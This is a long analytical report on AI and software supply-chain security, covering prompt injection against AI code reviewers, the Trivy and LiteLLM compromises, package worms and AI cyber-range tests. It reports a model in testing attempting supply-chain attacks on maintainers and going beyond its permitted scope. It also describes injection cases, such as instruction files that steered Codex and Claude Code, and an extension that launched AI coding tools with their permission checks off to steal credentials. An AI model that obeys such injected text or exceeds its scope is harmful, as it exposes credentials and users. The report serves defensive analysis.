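A low success rate per target can still produce many victims. Wang and colleagues confirmed 496 weaknesses. An attacker who made 15 attempts at each and succeeded against 2.0% of them, the rate measured for Opus 5, would exploit about ten. This would take more than 7,000 suspicious posts, which somebody might notice before the attacker finished, though nobody at Cline noticed a single issue that was open for five minutes.

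Success rates in realistic attacks have sometimes been far higher than in these benchmarks. Cline's agent used Claude Opus 4.5, which complied in all of Khan's tests. In October the security company Forever Security found a malicious instruction file aimed at OpenAI's Codex on a customer's computer. *A backdoored extension and malicious instruction files in AI coding tools* (2026) reports that when the company reproduced the attack, Codex ran the specified program in over 90% of attempts. Claude Code changed its settings as instructed in about half of the tests with a similar file. Coding agents are supposed to follow instruction files of this type, so resistance to suspicious text elsewhere may not help. On the customer's computer, Forever Security's software stopped the malicious package before installation.

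The benchmark results also come from Anthropic, which sells the models. In June it reported that Mythos 5 had the best result so far on Gray Swan's test, but scored between two earlier models on coding and computer-use safety. Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* criticizes the company for reporting declines in resistance to injection under a reassuring headline, and finds a similar pattern in OpenAI's documentation for GPT-5.5. A single average can hide a weakness in the setting where a project plans to use the model.

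### What the defenses cost

Some models resist injection by returning empty responses. The security company Reco tested Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 on adversarial inputs and gave them nearly identical safety scores. Fable 5 returned an empty response 61% of the time, while Opus 4.8 did so 1% of the time and usually explained why it was refusing. Because the inputs were adversarial, the test doesn't measure how often Fable 5 would fail to answer an honest contributor.

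An AI reviewer that stays silent when it sees suspicious text protects credentials, but it can leave a change unreviewed. If a project treats a missing review as approval, an attacker can add suspicious text on purpose to keep the reviewer silent. The project should block the change until a person has looked at it. Attackers can then easily create work for maintainers, although each attempt also draws attention to the attacker's account.

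Automatic safeguards can interfere with the defense too. In one test that Willison describes, a classifier that decides which actions Claude Code may take allowed it to start a malicious process. Claude Code then recognized that something was wrong and tried to stop the process, but the classifier blocked the command.

Nobody has published a good measurement of how many more flaws an AI reviewer misses when its owner removes its secrets and isolates it. There is some reason to expect the loss to be small. In the code-review tests by Yang and colleagues, agents mostly read and searched code and seldom ran it, and reading and searching don't require a publishing credential. An agent that proves vulnerabilities by triggering them needs to run code much more often, but it can do that on a disposable machine with nothing worth stealing.

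Restricting an agent's access makes it less useful, especially if it is supposed to finish jobs by itself. An agent that repairs a flaw, merges the patch and publishes a new release must have powerful access at some stage. A project can split this work so that an isolated agent reads the report and proposes a patch, and a person decides whether to release it, but the maintainer still has to spend time on each fix. Cline removed its review and triage agents altogether while it worked on a safer design.

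### Applying the deployment condition

An AI defender lowers expected loss only if the harm it prevents in a year (H) exceeds the chance that an attacker turns it against the project (p) multiplied by the resulting loss (L). The published evidence is mainly about p. Benchmarks measure how often a prompt injection works once the attacker's text reaches the model, and Wang and colleagues measured how often workflows let such text through. How often attackers try is largely unknown.

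Known compromises give a very rough lower bound on p. If Cline was the only project compromised in a year among some 500 with exploitable workflows, p for a carelessly configured agent would be about 0.2%. The true figure could be many times higher, because Cline's workflow may not have been in the sample and other projects may have lost credentials without knowing it. The tool in the earlier example, which prevents $100,000 of harm a year, breaks even when p is 2%. It would be worth running based on the known compromises, but not if more than nine out of ten compromises had gone unnoticed.

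The break-even chance is lower for a widely used project. Suppose an attacker used a turned agent to publish a malicious update that reached 1% of five million installations, and each affected developer spent $1,000 replacing credentials and checking for damage. The loss would be $50 million, and the break-even chance would fall to 0.2%, about the same as the rough lower bound.

These dollar figures are invented because nobody has published a full estimate of L, even for Cline. The company reported no evidence of exposed user data, but the payload was harmless, so Cline's actual loss is a poor guide to the loss a hostile attacker could have caused.

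H is the least measured of the three. Cline's agent mostly saved time on routine issues, and the company has not reported that the agent prevented any attack. The evidence for AI code reviewers is stronger, since the best ones catch many bugs that people have missed. Few of those bugs would have led to an attack, so that result can't be converted into harm prevented. But if an isolated reviewer with no access to secrets finds nearly as many flaws as one with full access, its owner can keep most of H and remove most of L without knowing the precise value of either.

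## Security tools as targets of supply chain attacks

A security tool can endanger its users even if it contains no AI. Trivy, a free scanner from Aqua Security, checks software against lists of known vulnerabilities. It has no language model, so an attacker can't control it with instructions hidden in a pull request. In March 2026, attackers altered Trivy and used it to steal credentials from its users' build pipelines. The attack did far more damage than any known attack through an AI security agent, which suggests that much of the danger comes from the access security tools have.

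### From a stolen token to LiteLLM

The attack began in Trivy's build pipeline, where one workflow ran code from strangers' pull requests with a token that allowed changes to many of Aqua Security's repositories. The security company BoostSecurity had detected weaknesses in Trivy's workflows on November 29, 2025, according to its *20 Days Later* (2026). On February 27, 2026, an account called MegaGame10418 apparently stole the token. The next day another account, hackerbot-claw, took over Trivy's repository, deleted years of releases and uploaded a malicious Trivy extension for code editors.

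Aqua Security disclosed the break-in on March 1 and replaced its credentials over a few days, without canceling all the old ones at once. Mondoo's *CVE-2026-33634* explains that an attacker with one working token could have used it to copy the new secrets during that time. Aqua Security's *Ongoing Investigation and Continued Remediation* (2026) confirms that the attackers kept some access. Cline had made a similar mistake about three weeks earlier, when it deleted the wrong token.

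At 17:43 UTC on March 19, the attackers altered 76 of the 77 version tags of Trivy's GitHub Action, which projects add to their pipelines to run the scanner. A tag is a label that points to one saved state of the code, and anyone with enough access to the repository can point it to another. BoostSecurity counted more than 10,000 workflows that referred to the Action. Those that used an altered tag began running malicious code, although their owners had changed nothing. The code collected credentials before running the real scan, so users saw the results they expected.

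The attackers also published a malicious version of the Trivy program, and other projects' automation helped spread it. At Homebrew, which distributes software for Mac and Linux, an automated account proposed the update. The update passed the automated tests and went live about 90 minutes later without human review.

Aqua Security says it contained the attack within three hours, but according to its own list of exposure times, the malicious program stayed available for another hour and the altered Action was available until 05:40 the next morning. On March 22, the attackers returned, published two more malicious versions and made some of the company's internal repositories public.

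By then they were attacking other projects. Integrity360's *When security scanners become the weapon* reports that between March 20 and 23 they released a self-replicating worm on npm and altered GitHub Actions from Checkmarx, another security company. On March 24 they published two malicious releases of LiteLLM, a Python package that connects programs to AI models. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) says they probably got in through Trivy, which LiteLLM's pipeline had been running as a security check.

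PyPI quarantined the LiteLLM releases after about 40 minutes. The package has more than 95 million downloads a month, according to Dream's *TeamPCP* (2026), which averages about 88,000 every 40 minutes. The estimate of 40,000 affected downloads that Ryan and colleagues cite is lower but plausible, since many users had pinned an older version. Dream also cites a report from Mandiant, Google's incident response company, that the wider campaign had affected over 1,000 cloud software environments by March 24.

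The malware in the altered Action was labeled as the work of TeamPCP, a criminal group. Aqua Security considers this attribution plausible but notes that someone else could have added the name to mislead investigators. In August, police in Western Australia charged two men whom the FBI calls alleged members of the group, according to SOCRadar.

### Whether a language model ran hackerbot-claw

The hackerbot-claw account described itself as an autonomous security research agent running on Claude Opus 4.5. Sharma (2026) reported in *hackerbot-claw* that the account had attacked at least seven repositories in about ten days, including projects from Microsoft and the monitoring company Datadog, and had run its code in at least four of them. *Active Exploitation of Weak GitHub Actions Configurations* (Robinson, 2026), an advisory circulated the same day, also called the campaign autonomous.

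The account's speed is good evidence of automation. Cohen (2026), in *Hackerbot-Claw*, found that the account once submitted code 11 seconds after copying a project, and probed another project about once a minute. However, an ordinary script with attacks prepared in advance could have done both. The account also adapted its method to each project and rewrote a failed prompt injection in a subtler form within 12 minutes, which is better evidence that it used a language model. A skilled person could also have done that, though probably not as easily across so many targets.

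Cohen also found signs that a person was involved. Someone manually started 10 of the 69 automated runs in the account's own repository, in four sessions. Half an hour after the Trivy theft, the account began updating its public profile less often, as if to attract less attention. Cohen calls autonomous operation highly likely in the summary, but concludes in the detailed assessment that a human operator chose the targets and made the main decisions while a language model wrote and submitted the attacks. The second conclusion fits the evidence better. The claim that the model was Claude Opus 4.5 comes from the account's own profile.

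A language model may not have been involved in the first theft. BoostSecurity's *MegaGame10418* reports that the account it is named after acted about five hours before hackerbot-claw attacked Trivy. A Trivy maintainer who studied the audit logs thought the same attacker was probably behind both accounts. Either way, the weakness was an ordinary one that a conventional scanner could find. The March attack required only the access that remained.

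An AI defender stopped one of hackerbot-claw's other attacks. The ambient-code project used Claude Code to review pull requests, and the account replaced the project instructions that Claude Code would read with its own. Claude Code recognized the attack within 82 seconds, refused to follow the new instructions and warned the maintainers. It also rejected a subtler second version, in a review that cost $0.39. Cohen calls this the only defense in the campaign that stopped an attack in progress.

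This is encouraging evidence from a real attack, but it covers only two attempts on one project. Sharma points out that the project had also restricted the commands Claude Code could run, so the attack would probably have failed even if the model had been fooled. But the project let any GitHub user trigger the reviewer and gave the workflow permission to change code, against Anthropic's advice. Without the command restrictions, stopping the attack would have depended entirely on the model not being fooled.

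### Trivy compared with an AI agent

Compromising a conventional scanner can give an attacker much the same access as compromising an AI agent in the same pipeline. The two attacks differ more in how the attacker gets in and what evidence remains.

| | Trivy | An AI agent in a build pipeline |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Access held | Any secrets that its part of the pipeline can reach | The same, often with permission to post or change code |
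| Ways in | Altering the program or exploiting a flaw in it | The same, plus text that strangers submit |
| Users affected | Potentially everyone who runs the altered version | Usually one project per injection, but everyone if the attacker can publish a new version |
| Evidence of an attack | Files that differ from the originals | The same if someone alters the agent; after an injection, only posts, logs and the agent's actions |

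Trend Micro argues that scanners are unusually dangerous targets because they need broad read access by design. Scanners that search for exposed passwords or check running systems do need that access, but LiteLLM's scan didn't need the credential for publishing to PyPI. LiteLLM has since rebuilt its pipeline with isolated environments and a separate release process. The same change would limit the damage from a compromised AI agent.

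The Trivy compromise affected more users than a typical injection. An attacker who tried every AI workflow that Wang and colleagues confirmed was exploitable might take over about ten. The Trivy attackers altered the scanner's tags and put over 10,000 workflows at risk in a single operation, although not all of those workflows ran the scanner while the malicious code was available. An injection can become equally serious, as it did at Cline, where the attacker gained the power to publish to every user.

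The alterations to Trivy were also easier to investigate than a prompt injection. GitHub had signed the original changes but not the forged ones, which were dated 2021 or 2022 but built on code from March 2026. After a prompt injection, the agent's files may be unaltered, so investigators have to find the text that misled the model, which the attacker may have posted only briefly, as at Cline. However, Claude Code reported the attempt to control it, whereas Trivy had no way to report tampering.

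Conventional attacks can also compromise AI tools. On October 29, 2026, a tampered version of Anthropic's Claude Code extension appeared in the marketplace of Cursor, a code editor. It was available for about 11 hours and affected at most 5,000 users, according to Cursor's *Security notice*. The extension tried to install a backdoor but failed on most machines because it lacked administrator rights and its malicious code contained errors.

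The attacker modified ordinary program code, and nothing in Cursor's account of the attack involves the language model. The attacker could have done the same to an extension that changed the editor's colors. Cursor responded by replacing its keys and rebuilding the marketplace, which suggests the weakness was there. Cursor found no evidence that Anthropic's official distribution was affected.

### What AI adds

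Prompt injection is the clearest addition, since it lets strangers influence a tool without altering it. AI also makes ordinary attacks easier to attempt. Datadog says current models are particularly good at finding and exploiting well-documented weaknesses, especially when they can see the results and try again. In a passage quoted by sysdesign-wiki, the company adds that this makes it easier for attackers to experiment and gives security teams more to do. That fits what Murphy and Stone expect, which is that easier attacks will reach targets that were once not worth the effort.

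AI has not changed which weaknesses matter most. Cohen traces five of hackerbot-claw's techniques to pipelines that gave elevated permissions to workflows handling material from strangers. Sophos' *When the attacker is an AI agent* reaches a similar conclusion about a different attack, in which an AI exploited a vulnerability and reused stolen credentials, as human intruders do. The report recommends familiar defenses, including blocking common exploit techniques and controlling access to accounts.

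In a newer kind of attack, the malicious Trivy extension that hackerbot-claw uploaded looked for five AI coding tools the developer might already have installed, started them with their permission checks off, and told them to collect credentials and send them out. The attacker needed little code for stealing data because the AI tools could do it with their own access. A scanner that looks for suspicious code has less to find in such an extension, though a language model might recognize the instructions as malicious.

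It isn't clear whether the method worked. Robert reports in *Trivy GitHub repository wiped by AI bot* that the extension was exposed for about 34 hours. One version included instructions for the AI tools to upload what they found to a repository with a particular name, and neither Robert nor Cohen found a public repository with that name. This is weak evidence that nobody lost data, because another version included instructions to use email, chat and other channels.

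AI tools also install a lot of software. *How AI coding tools could amplify software supply-chain attacks* (Adebayo, 2026) reports that the company Bloom Security found AI agents install about 70 packages a month on a typical work computer and close to 350 on some developers' machines. These figures exclude the packages' own dependencies. Developers didn't examine every dependency before AI either, but an agent can add a package that no person chose.

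### Package worms

A package worm spreads by using each victim's credentials to infect more packages. If a developer installs an infected package on a machine that holds an npm token, the worm copies the token and publishes infected versions of the packages the developer maintains. Other developers install those versions, and the process repeats without further work by the attacker.

Flare's *Supply Chain Ransomware* relays an account of the first large npm worm, which began on September 14, 2025, with a package from a medical software company. The worm reached about 187 packages in three days. If it grew at a steady rate, the number of infected packages doubled about every nine and a half hours. At that rate, a registry that stopped it after one day would have had about six packages to clean up. Delays in responding to a worm do much more harm than delays in responding to a single malicious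 release, because the number of places to clean up keeps growing.

The March 2026 worm that followed the Trivy attack infected at least 66 npm packages. By August, a worm could spread across three registries. Endor Labs' *Trojanized @7nohe/openapi-react-query-codegen Adds PyPI to a Self-Replicating npm Worm* describes an infected release that stole cloud credentials and republished itself on npm, PyPI and RubyGems, the Ruby registry. A registry can therefore remove every infected package it hosts and still receive new ones published with credentials stolen elsewhere.

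A short program can find a token and publish a package with it, so this copying does not require a language model. AI could help a worm disguise each copy differently, but the worms described here spread because developers' machines and pipelines held long-lived credentials.

### Fixing exact versions

Pinning a version protects users only if the name they pin can't later point to different code. Some projects had pinned Trivy's Action to a version number, but the attackers made most of the Action's version numbers point to different code. Aqua Security now advises users to pin the full commit hash, which can't be redirected this way because it is calculated from the code and its history.

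GitHub's interface could have misled a careful user because it displayed an "Immutable" badge next to the altered tags. The attackers may have made the releases immutable after tampering with them, in which case the badge was accurate but the malicious version was the one locked in place.

People who used LiteLLM's official Docker image (a ready-made package of the program and everything it needs) were unaffected because the image pinned its dependencies to exact versions. Anyone who requested the newest version of LiteLLM during those 40 minutes, whether directly or through another package that depended on it, could have received the malicious one.

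However, using an exact version offers no protection if an attacker chose that version. BoostSecurity found that the Trivy attackers had altered the release workflow to use a particular commit hash for a common GitHub component. The hash belonged to a malicious imitation, although specifying one looked like good security practice. To notice this, a human or AI reviewer would have had to check where the commit came from. BoostSecurity recommends requiring signed commits as well, since both of the forged commits behind the malicious Trivy release were unsigned.

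Pinned versions also become outdated. A project that pinned Log4j in November 2021 would have kept the Log4Shell flaw until somebody changed the pinned version. Pinning lets a project choose when to update, but somebody still has to do it, and AI is increasing the number of security fixes to install.

### Publishing credentials and provenance

The attackers used a stolen token to upload the malicious LiteLLM releases directly to PyPI, bypassing the project's official release process. Trusted Publishing, which npm and PyPI both offer, replaces stored tokens with temporary credentials. The project tells the registry which repository and workflow may publish its package. Cline made this change after its own compromise.

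Publishing with temporary credentials would have left no long-lived PyPI token in LiteLLM's pipeline to steal. But an attacker inside a publishing workflow can still misuse a temporary credential, so publishing should be separate from the security scan.

The registry also has to identify the right repository. Bloom Security discovered that npm's Trusted Publishing recognized repositories by name instead of by their permanent ID. If an owner gave up a name, someone else could claim it and appear to be the trusted project without stealing any credential. Adebayo reports that more than 1,500 packages were vulnerable, with over 10 million combined downloads. GitHub, which runs npm, released a fix on October 2, 2026, almost four months after Bloom reported the flaw.

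Bloom says it also blocked a customer's AI agent from installing one of these packages. This shows that agents used packages with the weakness, but it doesn't establish that anyone had tampered with that package. The flaw means that a single mistake at a registry can weaken many projects at once, including careful ones. It isn't a good reason to go back to stored tokens, since attackers stole and used such tokens at both Cline and LiteLLM.

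A provenance record is a signed statement of which repository, workflow and code version produced a package. If LiteLLM had normally published these records and its users had required them, a direct upload without one would have stood out. Comparing releases with the public code can serve the same purpose, and LiteLLM did this after the attack to check 20 earlier versions.

A malicious package can have a valid record, as the infected npm release that Endor Labs found in August did. If attackers gain control of a project's workflow, the record can be accurate even though the software is malicious. Trivy's malicious March release would have posed the same problem, because the project's real release workflow built it from a commit that the attackers supplied.

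A stricter check that required commits to be signed and on the main branch would still have rejected the Trivy release. Its commit was unsigned and did not belong to any branch (a line of development in a repository). But an attacker who gets a change accepted through ordinary review, as Jia Tan did at XZ Utils, could satisfy both requirements.

### Waiting before installing

A simpler defense is to wait until a release has been public for some time before installing it. This works if someone else finds and removes a malicious release during the wait. A one-day wait would have had the following results against the recent attacks.

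| Malicious release in 2026 | Time available | Would a one-day wait have been enough? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| LiteLLM, March | About 40 minutes | Yes |
| Trivy program, March 19 | 3 hours 20 minutes | Yes |
| Claude Code extension in Cursor, October | About 11 hours | Yes |
| Trivy's GitHub Action, March | About 12 hours | Probably not, because the altered versions looked old |
| Trivy editor extension, February | About 34 hours | No |

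A simple waiting rule would not have blocked the altered Action, because the attackers copied the original authors and dates onto their changes, which made the version appear to be years old. Users also needed to pin the hash so that their pipelines would reject the changed code.

Waiting longer before installing new releases avoids more attacks, but some malicious code stays hidden for months. A week's wait would not have stopped the SolarWinds backdoor, which went unnoticed for most of 2020, or the XZ Utils backdoor, which went undetected for about a month.

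Waiting also removes one source of warnings, since users are often the people who discover an attack. According to Integrity360, researchers at FutureSearch found the LiteLLM compromise because a mistake in the malware crashed one of their machines. (Integrity360 puts the discovery at 11:48 UTC, about half an hour after LiteLLM says PyPI had quarantined the releases, so at least one of these times must be wrong.) If everyone had waited a day and nobody had examined the package in the meantime, the crash would have come a day later.

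Suppose 100 companies install a malicious release on its first day, and each has an independent 2% chance of noticing something wrong. The chance that at least one notices is 87%. If 90 of the companies wait a day, the chance that at least one of the other ten notices falls to 18%. Most of the time, the 90 would then install the malicious release the next day because nobody had reported a problem.

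Security companies' scanners can detect malicious releases without putting real users at risk, sometimes within minutes, as with the agent-framework releases in November. AI vetting and delayed installation therefore complement each other. The delay gives a person time to check the scanner's alert before most users install the release, so the registry doesn't have to choose between automatically blocking legitimate software and letting malware through.

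Detection alone is not enough. BoostSecurity says its monitoring flagged strange activity by Trivy's automated account during the March 19 attack, but the first cleanup it records began more than three hours after the attack started. During a waiting period, someone has to see the alarm and have the authority to remove the release.

The main drawback of waiting is that security fixes arrive later. For a company that takes 90 days to install fixes, one more day adds about 1% to its exposure. The delay matters much more for a company that normally patches within hours, since attackers can use AI to turn a published fix into an attack. Such a company could exempt urgent fixes from the wait, but it should have someone check them first, because an attacker can label a malicious release as an urgent security fix.

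## Who has the tools

AI doesn't help all defenders equally, even when they face many of the same attackers. A large company that installs fixes within hours can pay for strong models and for people to act on the results. A volunteer who maintains a logging library may get free scans but still has to make the repairs. A small online shop that uses the library and takes three months to install fixes may have nobody assigned to that job. Attackers can target any of the three, and they can use AI too.

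### How attackers use AI

Amazon's cloud business, AWS, linked four compromised npm packages to one group in *Amazon identifies North Korean hacker group behind open-source supply chain attacks*, published on July 29, 2026, and updated in August. The group compromised typo-crypto in March 2025, debug and chalk that September, and axios, which has more than 100 million weekly downloads, in March 2026. Amazon has medium confidence in this attribution, which it bases on reused code, similar methods and the servers that controlled the malware. It thinks the group was after money and used typo-crypto, which few people downloaded, for practice.

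The group compromised debug, chalk and axios by deceiving a trusted maintainer and then publishing a malicious update. The debug and chalk releases affected about one in ten cloud environments within two hours, according to figures from Wiz that Amazon cites. The four attacks show how much an attacker can gain by fooling one person, but they are not evidence that AI has strengthened attackers, because Amazon doesn't say that the group used AI in any of them.

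Amazon describes how attackers in general use AI. Poor English, thin documentation and recycled code used to expose many malicious packages. A model can now write thousands of lines of tidy code around a backdoor, with convincing documentation, a plausible change history and a fake maintainer. It can also make every copy different, so a scanner that looks for known malware finds no match. Amazon gives no figures for how common such packages are.

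Attackers don't need a language model to publish in bulk. AWS reports a "token-farming" campaign in which attackers published more than 150,000 packages to a registry to try to collect cryptocurrency rewards. If JFrog included them in its count of 171,000 malicious npm packages for 2025, the campaign could explain the whole increase over 2024.

AI may help more with attacks that depend on trust. Amazon has seen attackers publish a useful package and maintain it for weeks or months before abusing it. Jia Tan spent more than two years on XZ Utils, much of it on routine work that a model can now do. With a model's help, one person could probably maintain dozens of such identities at once, though Amazon doesn't report a case.

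Other attack methods exist only because developers use AI. Coding assistants sometimes recommend packages that don't exist. In "slopsquatting", an attacker registers the invented name and waits for someone to install the package. Amazon also expects more malicious packages to contain hidden instructions for AI reviewers.

Amazon describes another trick that works with or without AI. A package can be harmless when it is published but load instructions from a server the attacker controls. The attacker can then make every installed copy malicious at once by changing what the server sends, without a new release. Scanning the package or waiting a day before installing it would probably not reveal this.

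### Faster attacks or new ones

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre has seen a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September, according to *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026). The attackers use programs, originally built for authorized security tests, that let a language model carry out an intrusion step by step. One of these programs, Artex, was reportedly used in an attack on the European Commission in October.

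The NCSC says that none of the weaknesses these attackers exploit are new, and that the tools give a typical attacker no new capability. The tools work faster and search more thoroughly than people, and they cost little to run, often using cheap open models or illegally resold access. Hackerbot-claw also exploited familiar weaknesses, breaking into projects through ordinary configuration mistakes. The tools are noisy and so easy to detect, although later versions may be quieter.

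Known attacks can do more harm when they become faster. A forgotten key might sit in a public file for years before a person comes across it, but an AI agent can find it in minutes. The NCSC thinks standard precautions would prevent nearly everything it has seen, but many organizations don't take them.

It isn't clear how much the total number of attacks has risen. Martin (2026) reported in September, in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*, that software makers had been issuing patches at record rates and that nobody had seen a comparable rise in attacks. The NCSC's November finding concerns attacks that involved AI, and their number can grow without raising the total if attackers are switching tools.

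### The Zero Energy test

The strongest models can do more than the tools the NCSC describes. According to the UK AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), two OpenAI models compromised the institute's hardest simulated company network, without human help, in every run they completed. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded 12 times and GPT-6 Astra 11 times, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

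The network, called Zero Energy, belongs to a fictional company that does sensitive research. The institute built it with a security firm and, unlike in an earlier range, left no deliberate way in. The models had to gain administrative control of the research systems without being told how. Zorz (2026) reports in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* that the models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built their own tools, which the institute had not seen in its earlier tests. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168.

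This is better evidence of a new ability than anything the NCSC has reported from real attacks. However, the conditions differed from those of a real attack in several ways:

| Condition of the test | How it affects the result |
| --- | --- |
| OpenAI's cyber safeguards were off | The public versions would refuse many of the requests |
| Automated protection ran, but no security team was watching | The test can't show whether defenders would have stopped the models |
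| A setup error gave the models wider access at the start | They could reach internal systems without first breaking through the outer ones |
| Some Windows protections were off, and the updates dated from before September 2026 | A fully protected network would have been harder to attack |
| The network was small, with no cloud services, real users or old software | The models had fewer ways in but less to search |
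| The models had no internet access or human guidance | A real attacker could have had both |

In a separate evaluation, *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, Irregular concludes that the model could endanger real systems but could not successfully attack fully hardened targets. Irregular also found that GPT-6 Astra was barely better than GPT-5.6 Sol at avoiding detection, scoring 52% to Sol's 51%. A company with people watching its network might therefore do much better than Zero Energy did.

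The Zero Energy test is weak evidence of whether a model can corrupt a supply chain, because the models didn't have to deceive a maintainer, get a change through review or publish a package that a registry wouldn't remove. In *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*, Gooding reports such attempts, along with independent tests in which the model went beyond its permitted scope. The attempts suggest that a model may choose this route without being told to, but they don't show that it would succeed.

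The test is more relevant to what happens after a supply chain attack. Because of the setup error, the models began roughly where an attacker would be after a victim had installed a malicious package. In the agent-framework attack, the service that collected stolen data captured at most 50 transmissions. If each had led to a different network like Zero Energy, with nobody watching, following up all 50 would have cost about $8,400 at the median price. Because skilled people would have charged far more, attackers used to concentrate on the most valuable victims, as the SolarWinds intruders did. With cheap agents, they could pursue nearly all of their victims.

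### How long a head start lasts

AI companies have tried to let defenders use the strongest models first. Anthropic did so with Mythos Preview through Project Glasswing. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) explains that OpenAI gives only vetted users of its Daybreak program access to a version of GPT-6.2 Astra that refuses fewer security requests. If defenders find and repair a flaw before attackers have a comparable model, those attackers never get to exploit the flaw.

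The head start therefore has to cover both the repair and its installation. Even if a project repairs a severe flaw as quickly as curl did, a typical company won't install the fix for about four months. Many projects are slower than curl, and even a lead of more than five months was too short for most of the flaws Anthropic had reported by May.

Safeguards on the public models can lengthen the lead. OpenAI says that in its tests, GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests for forbidden cyber help, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol, so about a fifth as many requests succeeded. But an attacker can rephrase a request, or avoid OpenAI's checks altogether by running an open-weight model, one whose trained parameters are free to download.

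The best evidence on how far open-weight models lag comes from The Last Ones, the AI Security Institute's 32-step simulated attack on a small, weakly defended network. In April 2026, Mythos Preview became the first model to complete it, succeeding in three of ten attempts. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 matched that rate. An updated version of Mythos Preview succeeded in six of ten, according to *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*.

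UK and US agencies later tested Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, apparently on the same simulation. TechInformed reports that Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, while the leading US models averaged 28.5. The later steps, which include compromising a build pipeline, take longer and require more specialist knowledge, so the gap is wider than the averages suggest. But TechInformed also reports that Kimi K3 completed the attack, which probably means it occasionally succeeded. If so, the first open-weight model completed the attack within about six months of Mythos Preview, since the test came before Moonshot released Kimi K3's successor in late October.

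The agencies judged that Kimi K3 could attack small, weakly defended company networks by itself if someone directed it and gave it initial access. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* adds that the model's safeguards did not block such work. A lead of several months over open-weight models may still help a bank, but it helps a small firm with weak defenses less, because an attacker doesn't need the best model to break in.

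Moonshot tried to reduce this danger in its next model, Kimi K3.1 Pro. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, reports that the company removed cyberattack material from the training data. This lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. Kimi K3 had scored 33%, so the removal undid about a sixth of the improvement between the two versions.

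General progress in coding and reasoning probably accounts for much of the rest, and a company can't remove that without making the model worse at everything. Moonshot released the weights on November 4 and can't recall them, so someone with enough computing power could train the model on the missing material. The removal still makes attacks somewhat harder for people who only download and run the model, and most criminals may be in that group.

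Restricted access also leaves out many defenders. A volunteer whose library is not on anyone's list of critical projects has to use the same public models as attackers, with the same refusals. Users of excluded projects can benefit indirectly, since everyone who installs a Windows update gets the fixes a Glasswing partner made. But there may be nobody searching for flaws in the small components deep in the supply chain.

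Some organizations with access to frontier models can't make full use of them. Quincy Castro, head of security at the software company Chainguard, said banks had used the models to find vulnerabilities they were not equipped to fix (Poireault, 2026, *How Coalitions Are Rallying to Secure Open Source for the AI Era*). Defenders also have to be more careful with automation than attackers do, because a company loses business if its agent shuts down its own website, while an attacker whose agent crashes a target can move on to the next one. Dave Chismon, an NCSC official, expects AI to favor attackers in the short term, partly because autonomous defenses are not yet mature enough to rely on.

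### Firms that install updates late

Murphy and Stone think the overall offense-defense balance matters little to firms that have neglected security. What matters more to them is whether attacking them pays, which it does only if

sR > C

where s is the chance that it succeeds, R is what the attacker gains from a success, and C is its cost. Suppose an attack on the online shop costs $10,000 in skilled labor and has a 20% chance of bringing in $30,000. The expected gain is $6,000, so a rational attacker leaves the shop alone. If AI lowers the cost to $1,000, the attack becomes profitable.

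Murphy and Stone expect AI to lower the cost of attacks by replacing skilled labor and helping people with little training. They also expect attackers to be less deterred, because AI could disguise the reused code and working habits that investigators often use to identify them. Attackers would also need less time to turn a published flaw into a working attack and find the companies that haven't fixed the flaw.

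Their main example is the 2017 breach of Equifax, a US credit-reporting company, which began with a flaw in the open-source component Apache Struts. Apache announced the flaw on March 6. Equifax patched most of its systems within days but missed one old web application. Attackers got in on May 13, 68 days after the announcement, and Equifax took another 76 days to notice. By then they had stolen records on about 148 million people. Auditors had told the company years earlier to keep an accurate inventory of its systems and automate its patching. With today's models, the attackers could probably have got in within days of the announcement.

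The main objection is that AI helps these firms too. Murphy and Stone accept much of this. An AI tool that tracked a company's software could have found Equifax's forgotten application, and AI review should reduce flaws in new code. They also expect defenders to eventually gain a decisive advantage in spotting intruders on their networks.

They reply that late adopters will get these benefits slowly. Modernizing an old network can take years, while attackers can adopt a new model in a day. Every company has its own mix of old and new systems, so someone has to adapt each tool to it. Security staff are already scarce, and if attacks increase across the economy, many firms will try to hire the same people at once.

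The same improvement in AI can help one company and harm another. Suppose attackers once needed 20 days to exploit a published flaw and now need two. A large company that uses AI to cut its installation time from 25 days to three reduces its exposure from five days to one. A small firm that still takes 90 days is exposed for 88 days, up from 70.

The objection is stronger for firms that rent their software as an online service, because the vendor installs the fixes for them. The shop could move its website to such a service and get fixes about as quickly as the vendor's largest customers. It would then depend on the vendor's supply chain, but that may still be better than relying on an old server that nobody updates.

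One of Murphy and Stone's assumptions has not held up well since 2025. They wrote that the speed of producing fixes was not a bottleneck for most systems, because vendors had met Project Zero's deadline for 96.9% of the flaws it reported. Many of those vendors are large companies, but for the open-source projects on Anthropic's list, producing fixes has become a bottleneck. This strengthens Murphy and Stone's conclusion, since even a firm that updates promptly must wait for a fix to be written.

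Murphy and Stone recommend that companies give one senior person authority over security and measure how long patches take to reach every machine. They also want governments to let consumers sue companies that lose their data through poor security, and to subsidize audits for small firms. The subsidies seem more useful for the online shop than the right to sue because, as Murphy and Stone concede, a small business may not know about its legal risk or be able to act on it.

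### Help for maintainers

OpenSSL's security team now receives roughly 70 reports and enquiries a month, up from about nine, Poireault reports. Well-staffed projects can keep up with a large volume. The Linux kernel project patched more than a thousand vulnerabilities in October, according to Martin's *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (2026). Many companies pay people to work on Linux, but most libraries have no similar support.

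Poireault counts at least five industry efforts that began between May and July 2026 to speed up repairs:

- IBM and its subsidiary Red Hat launched Lightwell, with $5 billion behind it, for the open-source packages that large companies use.
- Chainguard announced Athena.
- The Linux Foundation announced Akrites, which AWS has joined, to defend critical open-source software against attacks that use AI.
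- A financial-industry group within the Linux Foundation set up the Open Source Enterprise Resiliency Alliance.
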